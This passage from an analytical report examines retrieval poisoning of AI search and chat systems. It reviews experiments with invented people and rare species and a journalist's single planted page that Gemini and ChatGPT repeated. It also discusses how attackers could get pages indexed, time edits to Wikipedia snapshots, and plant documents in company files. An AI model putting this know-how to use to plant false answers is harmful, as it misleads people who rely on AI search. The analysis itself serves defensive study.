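| Rare species | Perplexity | 40% | 100% | 85% |

Even a few genuine pages about an obscure frog helped a great deal, mostly by keeping the poisoned page out of the results. If all the new errors came from cases where ChatGPT retrieved the poisoned page, about three-quarters of those cases went wrong (15 points out of 20). The same calculation gives a little under 40% for Perplexity. So once ChatGPT had retrieved the poisoned page, the genuine pages didn't protect it very well.

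The experiment was small, with five questions for each person or species. It also measured lost accuracy, which isn't the same as an attack success rate. In one of the paper's examples, Perplexity replied that sources disagree about whether the Amami tip-nosed frog has a pointed or blunt snout. That answer was worse than the original, but it didn't present the false claim as fact.

The best-known case from 2026 involved a single web page. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain described making both call him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to the extract in eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026), he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website. The article ranked him first based on a championship that doesn't exist.

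Gizmodo reported that within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews on its search page were repeating the claim almost word for word. ChatGPT repeated it too, but Anthropic's Claude did not. This is good evidence that one planted passage can be enough to change an answer on a public system that indexes the whole web. It also fits the argument that corpus size matters little when few pages compete.

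Presumably, though, nobody had ranked technology journalists by their appetite for hot dogs before, so Germain's page had no right answer to displace. He could also word the question to match his page. His result doesn't show that one page could change what the same systems say about the capital of France.

Product and health questions fall somewhere in between. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described promotional pages that put one option first and then list ten competitors, and said that ChatGPT repeats them to users. He had also found examples involving health information. Many pages discuss accounting software, but perhaps very few say which package is best for a particular trade. An attacker could look for narrow questions like that.

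The table sets out the field cases by how much else there was to read.

| Case | Other text on the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germain's hot-dog ranking | Almost none | Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated it, Claude did not |
| Choi and colleagues, invented people | Only the experimenters' own pages | Accuracy fell by 95 points on ChatGPT and 65 on Perplexity |
| Choi and colleagues, rare species | A few genuine pages | Accuracy fell by 15 points on both |
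| Chen and colleagues, sanctions and plane crash | News reports and official pages | GPT-5 used the false details, but the researchers had supplied the page |

None of these cases tests a contested question end to end, where a search engine must find the planted page unaided and a model must then choose between it and several good sources. No one varied the number of planted pages either. The field evidence therefore supports a budget of one planted page for subjects with no existing coverage, but it doesn't establish a budget for contested subjects.

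### Getting a passage indexed and keeping it there

In a benchmark, the experimenter adds the planted passages to the corpus, and they stay there until the test ends. A real attacker has to get them indexed, and the attack lasts only as long as they remain in the index. If an attack succeeds on 60% of queries while its page is indexed, but the page is indexed for only three days of a 30-day month, it succeeds on about 6% of that month's queries, assuming they are spread evenly.

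Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but other editors may soon reverse the change. Zou and colleagues' Wikipedia chatbot searched a fixed copy of the encyclopaedia. In a system like that, a false edit only has to last until the copy is made. It then stays in the corpus until the operator loads a newer copy, even if Wikipedia's editors removed it within the hour. A system that searches the live site would lose the false text as soon as editors removed it.

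Planting five passages could require editing five articles, and each edit gives an editor another chance to notice. A new article about an obscure subject may attract less attention. Choi and colleagues created a Wikipedia entry and a LinkedIn profile for an invented person, Vyrelin Drosamir, and ChatGPT and Perplexity used the fake content in their answers.

An attacker with a website can publish on the open web without anyone's permission. Germain spent 20 minutes writing and waited less than a day. His site belonged to a working journalist, however, and a search engine might have treated a new, anonymous site differently. Publishing five pages on one site takes little more effort than publishing one, but a system that limits results from the same site would discard most of them. Placing five pages on five sites that a search engine already trusts would be far harder, and this may be the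 largest practical difference between one planted passage and five.

A page the attacker controls can stay online indefinitely, but its effect may not last. When Gizmodo later asked Google which technology journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview said that none were known for it. Google may have intervened, or reporting about the hoax may have given the search engine many new pages on a subject that previously had almost none. An attacker who avoids publicity would not create this competition, so a false claim about a minor product could last much longer.

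Inside a company, an employee with permission to edit a shared folder can add five documents as easily as one, and they will stay until somebody deletes them. The main deterrent is the risk of being identified, as document systems often record who wrote what. Outsiders may also be able to plant passages if the company indexes incoming email, support requests or documents from suppliers.

Private collections could be especially vulnerable to a single planted document. A company may have only one page on how to claim travel expenses, so a planted page would compete with just that one, whereas a planted page about a public fact might compete with hundreds. But the owner of the real page can check the system's answer against it and mark the page as the official version. None of the experiments covered here measures how many planted documents it takes to change an answer in a working company's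 files, or how long they remain before anyone notices.
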